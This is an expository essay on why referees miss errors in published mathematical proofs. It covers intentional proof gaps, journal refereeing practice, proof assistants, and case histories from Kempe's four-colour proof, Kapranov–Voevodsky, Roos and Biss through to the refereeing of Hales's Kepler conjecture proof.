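# Errors That Human Referees Miss in Long Mathematical Proofs

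## What a published proof contains and what a referee is asked to check

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a new result by logic alone from statements mathematicians already accept. Before a journal publishes a proof, the editor sends the paper to a referee, an expert who reads it and advises on whether to accept it. Referees sometimes pass proofs that are wrong. The mistake may be found within weeks or after half a century, and by then other mathematicians may have built on the result. The author may then publish an erratum, which corrects part of the paper, or a retraction, which withdraws the paper or its result. Concern over such mistakes has led some mathematicians to check proofs by computer, and it now extends to the long arguments that AI systems write, since experts often judge those by reading too.

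### What authors leave out

In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022), the mathematician Dierk Schleicher distinguishes two meanings of "proof". A formal proof is a sequence of arguments that starts from a given set of axioms and proceeds only by fixed rules of deduction. A practical proof is a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. Journals publish practical proofs, and the usual defence of them is that a reader can ask why any step holds, the author can answer by inserting smaller steps, and the two could in principle continue until they reached the axioms.

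Authors leave out routine steps on purpose. The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen explains in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024) that a proof with every detail written down would be too long for other mathematicians to take in. In one report he collected, the referee wanted the paper shortened because one of its authors had already explained many of the methods elsewhere. Authors replace missing steps with phrases like "it follows that" or "it is easy to see that", which work only for readers with much the same training as the author.

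Even a careful textbook leaves parts of a proof to the reader. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, another contributor to Bayer and colleagues, gives an example from a calculus book known for its rigour. The book's author picks two points a and b in an interval, with a smaller than b, but no such pair exists if the interval is a single point. The proof is still correct, but the reader has to supply the missing case.

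The philosopher Don Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, named several kinds of gap. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* (2014) quotes and discusses his definitions. An author leaves an enthymematic gap by not writing out the full sequence of statements in mind. Usually the author has checked the omitted steps and drops them for brevity. An author leaves an untraversed gap when he or she has never tried to verify directly that each statement follows from earlier ones by a basic inference, one that mathematicians accept without further argument. Hamami describes the enthymematic gap as a failure of communication and the untraversed gap as a failure of performance, because the author has not done the checking.

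Suppose a proof divides into thirteen cases, and the author prints two and adds "the other eleven are similar". If the author worked through all thirteen, the omission only affects the style. But if the author worked through only two and assumed the rest were similar, nobody has checked the other eleven, and one of them may be false. The printed words are the same either way, so a referee has to work through the eleven cases or ask the author to find out.

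Fallis did not think untraversed gaps were always a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, he argued that some gaps are "universally untraversed", meaning that no mathematician has ever bridged them, and that mathematicians at least sometimes accept proofs that contain them. If he is right, a theorem can enter the accepted literature without anyone, including its author, having gone through every step.

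### Four kinds of fault

Faults in a proof differ greatly in how they affect the theorem. We can illustrate this with a short proof that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime number p greater than 3. First, p² − 1 equals (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4 and their product is divisible by 8. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is divisible by 3, and it cannot be p, so the product is also divisible by 3, and hence by 24.

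A misprint would be writing "p² + 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1)" in the first line and the correct formula everywhere after it. Readers correct it without noticing.

A repairable error is a wrong step that someone can correct so that the theorem still stands. Suppose an author writes that p − 1 and p + 1 are both divisible by 4. This is false for p = 5, because 6 is not divisible by 4. But the proof needs only one of the two numbers to be divisible by 4, so the author can repair it by claiming only that.

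Now suppose another author uses the same wrong sentence to claim more. If both factors were divisible by 4, their product would be divisible by 16, and with the factor of 3, p² − 1 would always be divisible by 48. This is a false theorem, a published result whose statement is untrue, and no repair of the proof can save it. For p = 5, p² − 1 is only 24. A referee who tested only p = 7 would get 48 and might be reassured. How serious the wrong sentence is depends on what the author concludes from it.

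The remaining kind of fault is a gap that cannot be filled. Suppose someone argues that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, because there are infinitely many primes and every prime except 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3. The conclusion does not follow, because splitting an infinite set in two guarantees only that at least one part is infinite, and that part could be the primes with remainder 3. The claim is true, but any argument that filled the gap would be a complete proof by itself, and the original argument would add nothing to it. In research, where nobody has another proof at hand, finding such a gap makes the theorem an open question again.

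Real cases do not always fit under one of these headings. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, calls a proof "fixable" if experts can correct its mistakes without creating significant new mathematics, but he concedes that it is not always clear what counts as significant. Opinions can also change, as he shows with Camille Jordan's nineteenth-century proof that a closed curve which never crosses itself divides the plane into exactly two parts. For some time mathematicians thought the proof hopeless, but many now consider its flaws modest and repairable. A referee who gets stuck has to guess whether a proof is fixable within the time allowed for one report, and some tell the editor that they are unsure. One wrote, in a report that Greiffenhagen collected, that the proof had a gap of unknown seriousness.

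### From submission to report

Much of what outsiders know about the refereeing procedure comes from Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people working for publishers, and collected 120 short assessments of papers and 100 full reports. His sample leans towards prestigious journals, so it reflects their practices better than those of other journals.

Refereeing at the leading journals has had two stages since about the early 2000s, when submissions had grown faster than the supply of willing experts. The editor first asks one or more senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on the importance of the result. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) reproduces an editor's request for a view on whether the results merit publication "assuming that all the proofs are correct and clearly written". One editor expected such an opinion to take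 one to five minutes, while another thought an expert could form a good idea in half an hour. The person giving it normally reads the introduction and skims the rest. The editor looks for someone to check the proofs, often a younger mathematician with more time, only if the opinion is favourable. At some journals, editors put the paper's chances of acceptance at this point at 80 to 90 per cent. At others the chances are still below half, because the technical referee also judges importance.

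That technical referee usually works alone. Editors told Greiffenhagen that a second full report would waste scarce effort, and they reserve it mainly for especially noteworthy results, top journals, or papers whose methods come from different fields. The referee generally knows who wrote the paper but remains anonymous to the author. In 2022, the American Mathematical Society (AMS) began hiding authors' names from referees at two of its journals, about half a century after mathematicians' objections stopped an earlier attempt.

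According to Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, editors normally give referees few instructions apart from a deadline, on the understanding that referees know what is expected. They quote a handbook by the mathematician Steven Krantz, which recommends three questions that go back to the Cambridge mathematician J. E. Littlewood: "Is it new?", "Is it correct?" and "Is it surprising?" A specialist can largely settle novelty and surprise from the introduction and a knowledge of the literature, but checking correctness takes days.

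Mathematicians disagree about how much checking a referee should do. The AMS asks that a referee be "reasonably convinced" of a paper's accuracy, and the editors whom Greiffenhagen interviewed all placed the main responsibility on the author. One of them compared a thorough check of the details to repeating the experiments in a laboratory science. *How to referee a math paper* uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose. It argues that reviewers in particle physics do not rebuild the experiment, and that mathematicians have long training in checking their own proofs and need a referee's help in communicating them. Each position is a reasonable division of labour. But as Geist and colleagues point out, reports are confidential and referees anonymous, so the journal's readers cannot tell whether a given paper was checked line by line or skimmed sympathetically. The uncertainty also accumulates,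 since a theorem that relies on earlier papers depends on the refereeing of those papers too.

The referee writes a report of perhaps one to five pages, with a recommendation, a short argument for it and a list of corrections. The author may then revise the paper and resubmit it for another round. Authors expect to wait more than six months for a decision, and some wait a year before enquiring. Greiffenhagen cites a comparison between disciplines in which the delay from preprint (the version an author puts online before review) to journal publication was longest in mathematics, at over a year, and shortest in physics, at under six months. Referees spend little of that time reading. His interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent weeks on a single paper.

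### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), that checks every logical step of a proof written in its own language. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In prose, the proof needs two lines:

> Let m and n be even, so that m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b. Then m + n = 2(a + b), which is even.

With every step stated, it looks more like this:

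1. m and n are even whole numbers (assumption).
2. A whole number x is even exactly when x = 2k for some whole number k (definition).
3. m = 2a for some whole number a (from 1 and 2).
4. n = 2b for some whole number b (from 1 and 2).
5. m + n = 2a + 2b (from 3 and 4, by substitution).
6. 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) (distributive law).
7. m + n = 2(a + b) (from 5 and 6).
8. a + b and m + n are whole numbers (sums of whole numbers are whole numbers).
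9. m + n = 2k for some whole number k, namely a + b (from 7 and 8).
10. m + n is even (from 2, 8 and 9).

The kernel, a small core of the program, accepts or rejects each step by applying a fixed list of rules. Users rarely type all ten lines. Lean, for instance, has commands that find routine algebra such as steps 5 to 7, but the kernel still checks their output, so a bug in the search cannot by itself let a false step through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a gap in a formal system as a line that does not follow from earlier lines and the axioms by an explicitly stated rule. If the kernel works as it should, a complete proof that it has accepted contains no such line. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions express what the author meant. If step 2 allowed k to be a fraction, every whole number would count as even, and the kernel would accept a proof of a worthless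 theorem.

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it, along with the definitions and theorems it uses, in the language of a proof assistant, a program that can then check it. Opinions differ on how hard this is for an ordinary proof. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, held that translating a good proof takes only patience, though a great deal of it. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) calls this view almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians today. In an earlier paper, which drew on the experience of people who formalize proofs, Hamami concluded that producing a formal derivation from an existing proof is almost never routine. Until someone formalizes a particular proof, then, the claim that it can be formalized is an expert judgement. Lamport, in Bayer and colleagues, recommends a compromise for human readers, in which numbered steps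 are arranged in levels, as in an outline, and every assumption and established fact has a name, so that a reader can see what each step relies on.

Journals do not ordinarily require any of this, and editors rely on the referee's report. In one report that Greiffenhagen collected, the referee had followed the argument in detail and found no mistakes. In another, the referee had not checked everything but was "quite comfortable with the overall structure of the arguments". Editors accept papers on both kinds of report. How much can anyone conclude about a long argument, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, when an expert has read it and found no error?

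## Case histories of published proofs later found wrong

For some published proofs that turned out to be wrong, we know in detail who found the mistake, how they found it and what effects it had. The cases below come from different fields and periods. The theorem itself was false in some of them and true in others.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which stood until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that one of its steps does not work. Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof in 1880, which also stood for eleven years (Brent, 2021, *Some instructive mathematical errors*).

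To prove that four colours are enough for any map, Kempe supposed that some map needs five and took the smallest such map. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so he removed one such country, X. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. Kempe then put X back. If its neighbours use only three colours, X can have the fourth. If they use all four, part of the map has to be recoloured to free a colour for X.

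Kempe's tool for this is now called a Kempe chain. It consists of every vertex you can reach from a starting vertex by moving only through vertices of two chosen colours, one of them the starting vertex's own. Swapping the two colours throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because no neighbouring vertex outside the chain has either colour.

The proof correctly handles the case where X has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. If the red–green chain from the red neighbour does not reach the green one, swapping its two colours turns the red neighbour green, and X can be red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, a path in it forms a closed loop with X. The blue neighbour is on one side of the loop and the yellow one on the other, so the blue–yellow chain from the blue neighbour cannot reach the yellow one. Swapping the colours in that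 chain turns the blue neighbour yellow, and X can be blue.

For a vertex with five neighbours, Kempe needed two colour swaps, which can interfere with each other. A graph with nine vertices is enough to show this. MathWorld's *Fritsch Graph* describes it as the skeleton of a triaugmented triangular prism, a triangular prism with a pyramid on each of its three square faces. Let X be a vertex with five neighbours, P, Q, R, S and T in order around it, and let U, V and W be the other three vertices.

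| Vertex | Neighbours | Starting colour | After swap at Q only | After swap at S only | After both swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | P, Q, R, S, T | none | none | none | none |
| P | X, Q, T, U, W | red | red | red | red |
| Q | X, P, R, U | blue | yellow | blue | yellow |
| R | X, Q, S, U, V | green | green | green | green |
| S | X, R, T, V | blue | blue | red | red |
| T | X, P, S, V, W | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |
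| U | P, Q, R, V, W | yellow | blue | yellow | **blue** |
| V | R, S, T, U, W | red | red | blue | **blue** |
| W | P, T, U, V | green | green | green | green |

The neighbours of X use all four colours. Changing R from green to red does not free green for X, because the green–red path R–V–W–P connects R to P, and the swap would turn P green. Changing R to yellow would likewise turn T green, because the green–yellow path R–U–W–T connects R to T.

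Kempe used these two paths as barriers. The path R–V–W–P forms a loop with X that separates Q from S and T. The blue–yellow chain from Q, which consists of Q and U, therefore cannot reach S or T, and swapping its colours turns Q yellow. The path R–U–W–T also forms a loop with X, and this loop separates S from P and Q. The blue–red chain from S consists of S and V, and swapping its colours turns S red. Kempe concluded that X no longer has a blue neighbour and can be coloured blue.

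Either swap is valid by itself, but the first turns U blue and the second turns V blue, and U and V are adjacent. Making the swaps one after the other does not help. Once U is blue, the green–yellow path R–U–W–T is broken and no longer blocks the blue–red chain from S, which now runs along S–V–U–P. Swapping the colours on that chain turns P blue, so X again has neighbours of all four colours.

The method fails here because the two fences cross at W. When they do not cross, both swaps are safe, so a reader who sketches the general case with two separate arcs will see nothing wrong. The method can also succeed on this graph from a different starting colouring. If W had been blue, the green–red chain from R would have stopped at V, and a single swap would have freed green for X. Mathematicians who have programmed Kempe's method find that, for some graphs, its success depends on how they number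 the vertices. A referee who tried a few small maps could easily have seen it work every time.

Removing a certain edge from the Fritsch graph gives the Soifer graph, which is smaller than Heawood's own counterexample to Kempe's argument. According to MathWorld's *Soifer Graph*, Gethner and Springer proved in 2003 that no smaller graph is a counterexample.

Heawood also saved part of the proof. With five colours available, X has no colour left only if its five neighbours all have different colours, and then one swap is enough to free one. *Map colouring*, a section of an online textbook, credits him with proving in this way that five colours suffice for any map. The four-colour theorem was open again for 86 years, until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, says their computation took about 1,200 hours, and lists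 a second proof and a formal verification that came later. Theorem of the Day, a website on famous theorems, says Kempe's paper contained the essence of the eventual proof. But the repair took so much new mathematics that his proof was not "fixable" in D'Alessandro's sense.

### Kapranov and Voevodsky on infinity-groupoids

Heawood found the faulty step but did not settle whether the theorem was true. In the next case, a critic showed that the theorem was false but could not find the faulty step, and one of its authors continued to believe it for fifteen years.

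In 1991, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published what they believed was a proof of an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's. Grothendieck had proposed describing a space algebraically by recording its points, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those deformations, and so on without end. Mathematicians call such a record an ∞-groupoid. It should capture the space's homotopy type, the features of its shape that survive stretching and bending. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that *strict* ∞-groupoids can capture every homotopy type. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the rules for combining paths and deformations hold as exact equations, while in a weak one they need only hold up to a further deformation.

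In 1998, Carlos Simpson proved that no strict ∞-groupoid captures the ordinary sphere, the surface of a ball. The central observation in Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, is short enough to give here. Fix a point of the space, and consider deformations that start and end with the path that never leaves that point. Each sweeps out a closed surface. Two of them, a and b, can be combined side by side, written a · b, or one after the other, written a ∘ b. In a strict groupoid, the two operations obey an exact interchange rule:

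> (a · b) ∘ (c · d) = (a ∘ c) · (b ∘ d)

Let e be the deformation that does nothing. Inserting e in two different ways gives

> a ∘ b = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = a · b
>
> a ∘ b = (e · a) ∘ (b · e) = (e ∘ b) · (a ∘ e) = b · a

so a · b and b · a are exactly equal. In an actual space we can also exchange a and b, by sliding them past each other, but there are two ways round. On the sphere, the two ways are really different, and no deformation turns one into the other. Topologists measure the difference with a quantity called the Whitehead product, which is not zero for the sphere. A strict groupoid treats the exchange as an equality, so it cannot record the difference.

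Simpson did not claim this phenomenon was new. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had published a similar negative result in 1981, in the same journal that later printed Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper. Kapranov and Voevodsky knew of it, but pointed out that it covered a narrower kind of groupoid, in which every path and deformation has an exact inverse. Clemens Berger's more recent result covered their kind of groupoid, but only for the standard method of turning groupoids into spaces, and they had built their own method. Simpson therefore proved the negative result for every method that meets a minimal requirement, which theirs was supposed to meet.

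Simpson could not say where Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof went wrong. He concluded that if two of their propositions are true, then their main corollary is false. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* reports that one paper or the other therefore had to contain an error. In *Univalent Foundations*, a set of lecture slides, Voevodsky (2014) recalled that he and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and had convinced each other that it did not apply. He remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013. He gave two reasons for the delay: Simpson had not located a mistake, so the mistake might have been Simpson's, and both Voevodsky and Kapranov had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians stopped using the result, but nobody came forward to challenge him or Kapranov.

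By that time other mathematicians had confirmed Simpson's conclusion. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) gives another argument for it, and *A Whirlwind Tour of the World of (∞,1)-categories* (2013) explains it in a survey. When Voevodsky finally accepted it, he told Nautilus (*In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*) that he and his coauthor had proved the assertion in all the difficult cases but had never checked the simple one, where it was false. He added a warning to the flawed paper's entry in his list of publications.

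Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, published the first demonstration of where the proof breaks. The mistake is in one sentence of the proof of Lemma 3.4, as others had already suspected. The sentence begins with "Therefore" and asserts that a sequence of elementary moves leads from one diagram to another. Hadzihasanovic built two diagrams that exchange a and b in the two different ways. If the moves existed, the Whitehead product would be zero on the sphere. It is not zero, so the sentence is false, and the theorem is false for the same reason.

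Hadzihasanovic blamed the long search on the intricacy of the subject and the paper's lack of detail. For example, the paper leaves the proof of Proposition 1.6 to the reader. Simpson wrote out that proof, and the proposition was true. The false sentence was in a proof that the paper did include.

The false theorem did little damage to later work, since researchers had stopped relying on it and homotopy theorists adopted various weak models. Part of the paper has also survived, as Hadzihasanovic proved a version of the main result of its first half. Simpson conjectured that the paper's argument would work if one relaxed only the rules for identities, which are the paths and deformations that do nothing.

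### The lemma in Voevodsky's 1993 paper

Voevodsky's other error was in a paper that people did use, "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", which he wrote in 1992–93. Its subject is motivic cohomology, a way of attaching algebraic invariants to the solution sets of polynomial equations. Spencer Bloch had published an influential paper in the same field in 1986, but Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. According to Voevodsky, this left almost all the paper's claims unsupported. The replacement for a single paragraph of the original ran to 30 pages, was not made public until 1993, and took many more years to be accepted.

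Suslin, Eric Friedlander and Voevodsky developed an approach that avoided Bloch's lemma and relied on Voevodsky's paper instead. From 1993 onwards, several groups of mathematicians studied that paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing an error. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky gave lectures at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake and that the lemma as stated could not be saved.

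He found a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006. Quanta Magazine's *Will Computers Redefine the Roots of Math?* also reports that he salvaged the result. The lemma was false, but the error was repairable for the theory as a whole.

Voevodsky thought participants in the series of seminars missed the error because readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. His explanation fits the fact that the error came to light once someone checked every line. But this is one author's account of his own paper, and we do not know how closely the participants read the proof of that lemma. The experience frightened him and was one of the reasons he later turned to proof assistants.

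### Roos's theorem on inverse limits

In 1961, Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem about inverse limits, which combine an infinite sequence of approximations into one object. Whole numbers can illustrate the difficulty it addresses. Suppose division by 10, 100, 1,000 and so on leaves the remainders 3, 33, 333 and so on. These remainders are consistent with each other, since 333 ends in 33 and 33 ends in 3. Each remainder comes from some whole number, but no single whole number leaves them all, because it would have to end in infinitely many 3s.

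Algebraists measure failures of this sort with an object called lim¹ ("lim-one"). If lim¹ is zero, a consistent choice at every stage always comes from one choice for the whole sequence. A standard test for this is the Mittag-Leffler condition, which applies to a sequence of groups in which each maps to the one before. The part of each group covered by maps from later and later groups must eventually stop shrinking. In the example, the groups are the multiples of 10, of 100, of 1,000 and so on. The part of the first group covered by later groups shrinks to the multiples of 100, then of 1,000, then of 10,000, and never stops shrinking, so the condition fails.

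For groups, the condition guarantees that lim¹ is zero, because one can make the choices in order and correct each new one to agree with the one before. Roos claimed the same for a large class of abelian categories, assuming that infinite products exist in them and behave well. Much of the algebra of groups still works in an abelian category, but the objects need not have elements. Correcting the choices means picking elements, so the proof for groups does not carry over directly.

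In 2002, Amnon Neeman outlined a counterexample to a theorem that he said many people had "known and used" since 1961. Bernstein quotes the summary of Neeman's refutation in *Proof errors*, an online list of faulty proofs.

In 2006, Roos showed that the theorem does hold if the category also has a set of generators. These are objects whose outgoing maps can distinguish any two different maps in the category, much as elements distinguish maps between groups. Many familiar categories have generators, including the category of modules over a ring, so mathematicians who had applied the theorem only there were unaffected. Those who had cited it in full generality had to check whether their categories had generators. The error probably lasted partly because a reader who tested the theorem on familiar examples would have found it true every time, just as a reader of Kempe could have coloured many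 maps without trouble.

Bernstein lists a similar case from complex analysis. In 1970, Baker implicitly answered a question about the regions that certain functions send into two separate target regions. Julien Duval later noticed a flaw in the argument, and in 2018 Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed that the correct answer was the opposite. Other mathematicians had already used Baker's argument to generalise and extend his result, so Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith included a summary of the affected papers.

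### A withdrawn theorem from the *Annals of Mathematics*

Neeman's counterexample settled whether the theorem was true, but a retraction often leaves that question open. In 2003, Daniel Biss published a paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, claiming that real vector bundles and matroid bundles are equivalent. A real vector bundle attaches a vector space to each point of a space. For example, the planes tangent to a globe, one at each point, form a vector bundle. A matroid bundle replaces each vector space with an oriented matroid, which keeps only combinatorial information about how vectors lie relative to one another, not their lengths or angles. If Biss had been right, topologists could have studied vector bundles through combinatorial data alone without losing anything essential.

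Daniel Biss's "The homotopy type of the matroid Grassmannian", published in 2003, drew no public objection until 2007, when Nikolai Mnëv posted a critique of it and a related paper by Biss online. In 2009, Biss published a correction that drew on Mnëv's work and acknowledged a serious gap in the proof. The gap left the claimed homotopy equivalence between the matroid Grassmannian and the real Grassmannian unproved, but did not show that it was false.

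Other retractions from leading journals have also left theorems unproved. Bernstein quotes several of the notices. In 2007, Semyon Alesker withdrew a theorem he had published in the *Annals* in 1999 and wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true". In 2009, Biss and Benson Farb retracted a theorem that had appeared in *Inventiones Mathematicae* in 2005 and said that it "should be considered an open problem". Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann reported in 2003 that they had been unable to prove the global result they had published in the same journal in 1994.

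Anyone who relied on such a theorem is worse off than those who used Roos's, because there is no corrected version to show which applications still hold. They have to find another proof or present their own results as depending on an unproved assumption.

### What lists of famous errors leave out

The table gives the number of years from publication, or from circulation for Voevodsky's lemma, to the first objection or the author's own discovery of the error.

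| Case | Years undetected | Kind of fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, 1879 | 11 | Wrong step that nobody could repair; theorem true | Heawood found a map on which the method fails |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1991 | 7 (22 until Voevodsky accepted it, 29 until Hadzihasanovic demonstrated the faulty step) | False theorem | Simpson proved that it fails for the sphere |
| Voevodsky's lemma, 1993 | 6 to 7 | False lemma; repairable error in the theory | Voevodsky found it while lecturing, with Deligne checking each step |
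| Roos, 1961 | 41 | False theorem; true with an added assumption | Neeman constructed a counterexample |
| Biss, 2003 | 4 (6 until the correction) | Gap not filled; theorem left unproved | Mnëv published a critique |

Nobody can work out from such a table how often published proofs are wrong, because collections of errors don't record how many proofs someone has checked with the same care. Nautilus reports two errors in about 60 papers by Voevodsky. This is not a reliable estimate of the error rate, since we are discussing his papers only because of the errors, and the figure includes only the errors that somebody found.

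Fame also affects the selection. The best-known mistakes in Brent are by prominent mathematicians, and Brent says that the list is by no means exhaustive. Two of his less famous examples suggest that the discovery of an error depends heavily on chance. Errors in his own 1976 paper on an algorithm for finding common divisors came to light only in 1997, when Donald Knuth was revising a textbook, although other authors had cited the paper several times in between. In 2016, Vassilev-Missana published a false formula about prime numbers in a refereed journal. The error might have gone unnoticed if Léo Agélas had not used the same argument in a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and sent it to Brent in 2021. Brent traced the error back to the earlier paper. Computing both sides of the formula for a single value was enough to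 refute it, since one side came to 1.2158542 and the other to 1.2230397.

Bernstein criticises the most familiar online list for concentrating on old cases, which can give the impression that the problem has disappeared. Part of this imbalance is unavoidable. An error in a paper from 2003 cannot yet have gone unnoticed for 41 years, so every list lacks the slowest discoveries among recent papers, and the delays observed for recent papers are too short to be typical. Bernstein's own list has more recent examples, but many come from cryptography, where someone may expose a faulty security proof by breaking the system, a test that most theorems in pure mathematics never face. In 2018, for example, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in a proof from 2004 and presented practical attacks on an encryption method that was an international standard.

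These histories also leave out most of what referees do well. When a referee finds a mistake, the author usually corrects or withdraws the paper quietly. We know that Nick Katz found the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while refereeing it only because the proof had drawn so much public attention. The histories also leave out refereeing failures when someone catches the error after acceptance but before publication. Brent recounts that the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* had accepted Hans Rademacher's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis and scheduled it for May 1945, when Carl Siegel found a flaw and Rademacher withdrew it.

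We do not have the referees' reports even in the well-documented cases, so we cannot tell whether a referee worked through the sentence in Kapranov and Voevodsky's Lemma 3.4 and believed it, or never got that far. The cases are also weak evidence about how a proof's length affects whether errors are missed. Roos's note was three pages long and Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper was eighteen, so readers can miss a mistake for years even when a proof is not long.

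## Very long proofs and the limits their referees reached

A few proofs have been so long, or so hard to follow, that checking them became news. We know enough about four to compare what the checkers did and what they could certify. They concern the Kepler conjecture, the classification of finite simple groups, Fermat's Last Theorem and the abc conjecture.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In that arrangement, the balls fill π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

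In his introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), a collection of their papers, Jeffrey Lagarias explains why a short proof was unlikely. Each ball has a region, the space closer to its centre than to any other centre. In Kepler's arrangement, every ball fills 74.05 per cent of its region. The conjecture would follow if no ball in any arrangement could fill more than that, but twelve balls can surround a thirteenth so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, of which it fills 75.47 per cent. Regular dodecahedra cannot fill space on their own, so the nearby regions must be larger, but a proof has to show that they are always large enough to compensate. Hales and Ferguson needed 49 pages just to describe their rule for sharing out space between neighbouring balls. The remaining problem involved roughly 40 balls at a time, with three coordinates for each.

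They solved it by supposing that a counterexample existed and eliminating every form it could take. They recorded which balls are close neighbours as a planar graph, a diagram of dots joined by lines that do not cross. They proved that the graph of a counterexample must meet many conditions, and a computer listed all the graphs that do. Each graph implied a set of inequalities about distances and angles. A second program replaced these with weaker, linear inequalities and showed that the weaker ones had no solution, so the originals have none either. A third program verified other inequalities that the argument uses throughout.

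The manuscript of the Kepler conjecture proof ran to about 250 pages. According to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), Hales's own programs came to well over 50,000 lines, and Ferguson wrote another 137,000 for his share of the calculations. A later proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines. The Kepler programs generated and solved about 100,000 systems of linear inequalities, and Hales puts their original running time at about 2,000 hours.

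Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, invited the authors to submit the proof and assigned it to twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth in Budapest. The referees did much of their work in a seminar at Eötvös University over three years. The programs, with their input and output, took up three gigabytes, and the referees did not try to inspect all of it. They tested the results for consistency, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic underlying the programs. They also ran some of their own computer experiments.

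In 2002, Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99 per cent certain the proof was sound. The referees had found no errors but could not rule them out without checking every line of the code. MacPherson wrote to Hales that they "have not been able to certify the correctness of the proof" and never would be able to, because they had run out of energy. He wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have led to a different result. The submission was several papers that read like laboratory reports, with notation and definitions that varied from one to the next. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the referees "became exhausted and quit". Henry Cohn, an editor at another journal, says more mildly in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that the proof seemed to work, but the referees lacked the time or energy to verify everything.

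The *Guest Editors' Foreword* (2006) to the journal issue that printed the full proof gives the most careful statement of what the referees could certify. Fejes Tóth co-wrote it, so it comes close to being the panel's own verdict. As Hales and colleagues quote it, the proof's many inequalities have "little internal structure", which "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably". The referees vouched for the proof's approach and for the specific assertions they checked in detail. Those assertions were "essentially correct in every case tested", and the process left the referees with "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of the proof approach".

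*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of the proof that relies on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities. If one inequality in a thousand is false and a referee tests a hundred at random, the referee will miss the false one nine times out of ten. Such sampling is good at detecting a faulty method, which would produce many wrong results, but poor at detecting a single slip. The proof has to eliminate every possible counterexample, so a single slip could leave the theorem unproved.

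The *Annals of Mathematics* printed an abridged version in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the whole proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* editors also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs, which is still on the journal's *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part in the traditional way, but the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". They look instead at how the authors have guarded against error. The editors' examples are interval arithmetic, code that an interested reader can follow, and calculations carried out more than once. In interval arithmetic, a program replaces each rounded number with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding cannot make a false inequality appear true.

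In 2003 Hales launched a project to formalize the proof, partly "to bypass the referees", and a large team completed it in 2014. While preparing for it, he and his colleagues found an incomplete argument in the part of the published proof written for human readers, and they needed a substantial new argument to complete it. The referees had been right about the approach but had missed this gap. The published text also omitted a lot of detail. Hales recalls that when he wrote the argument out more formally, the text at one point reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000.

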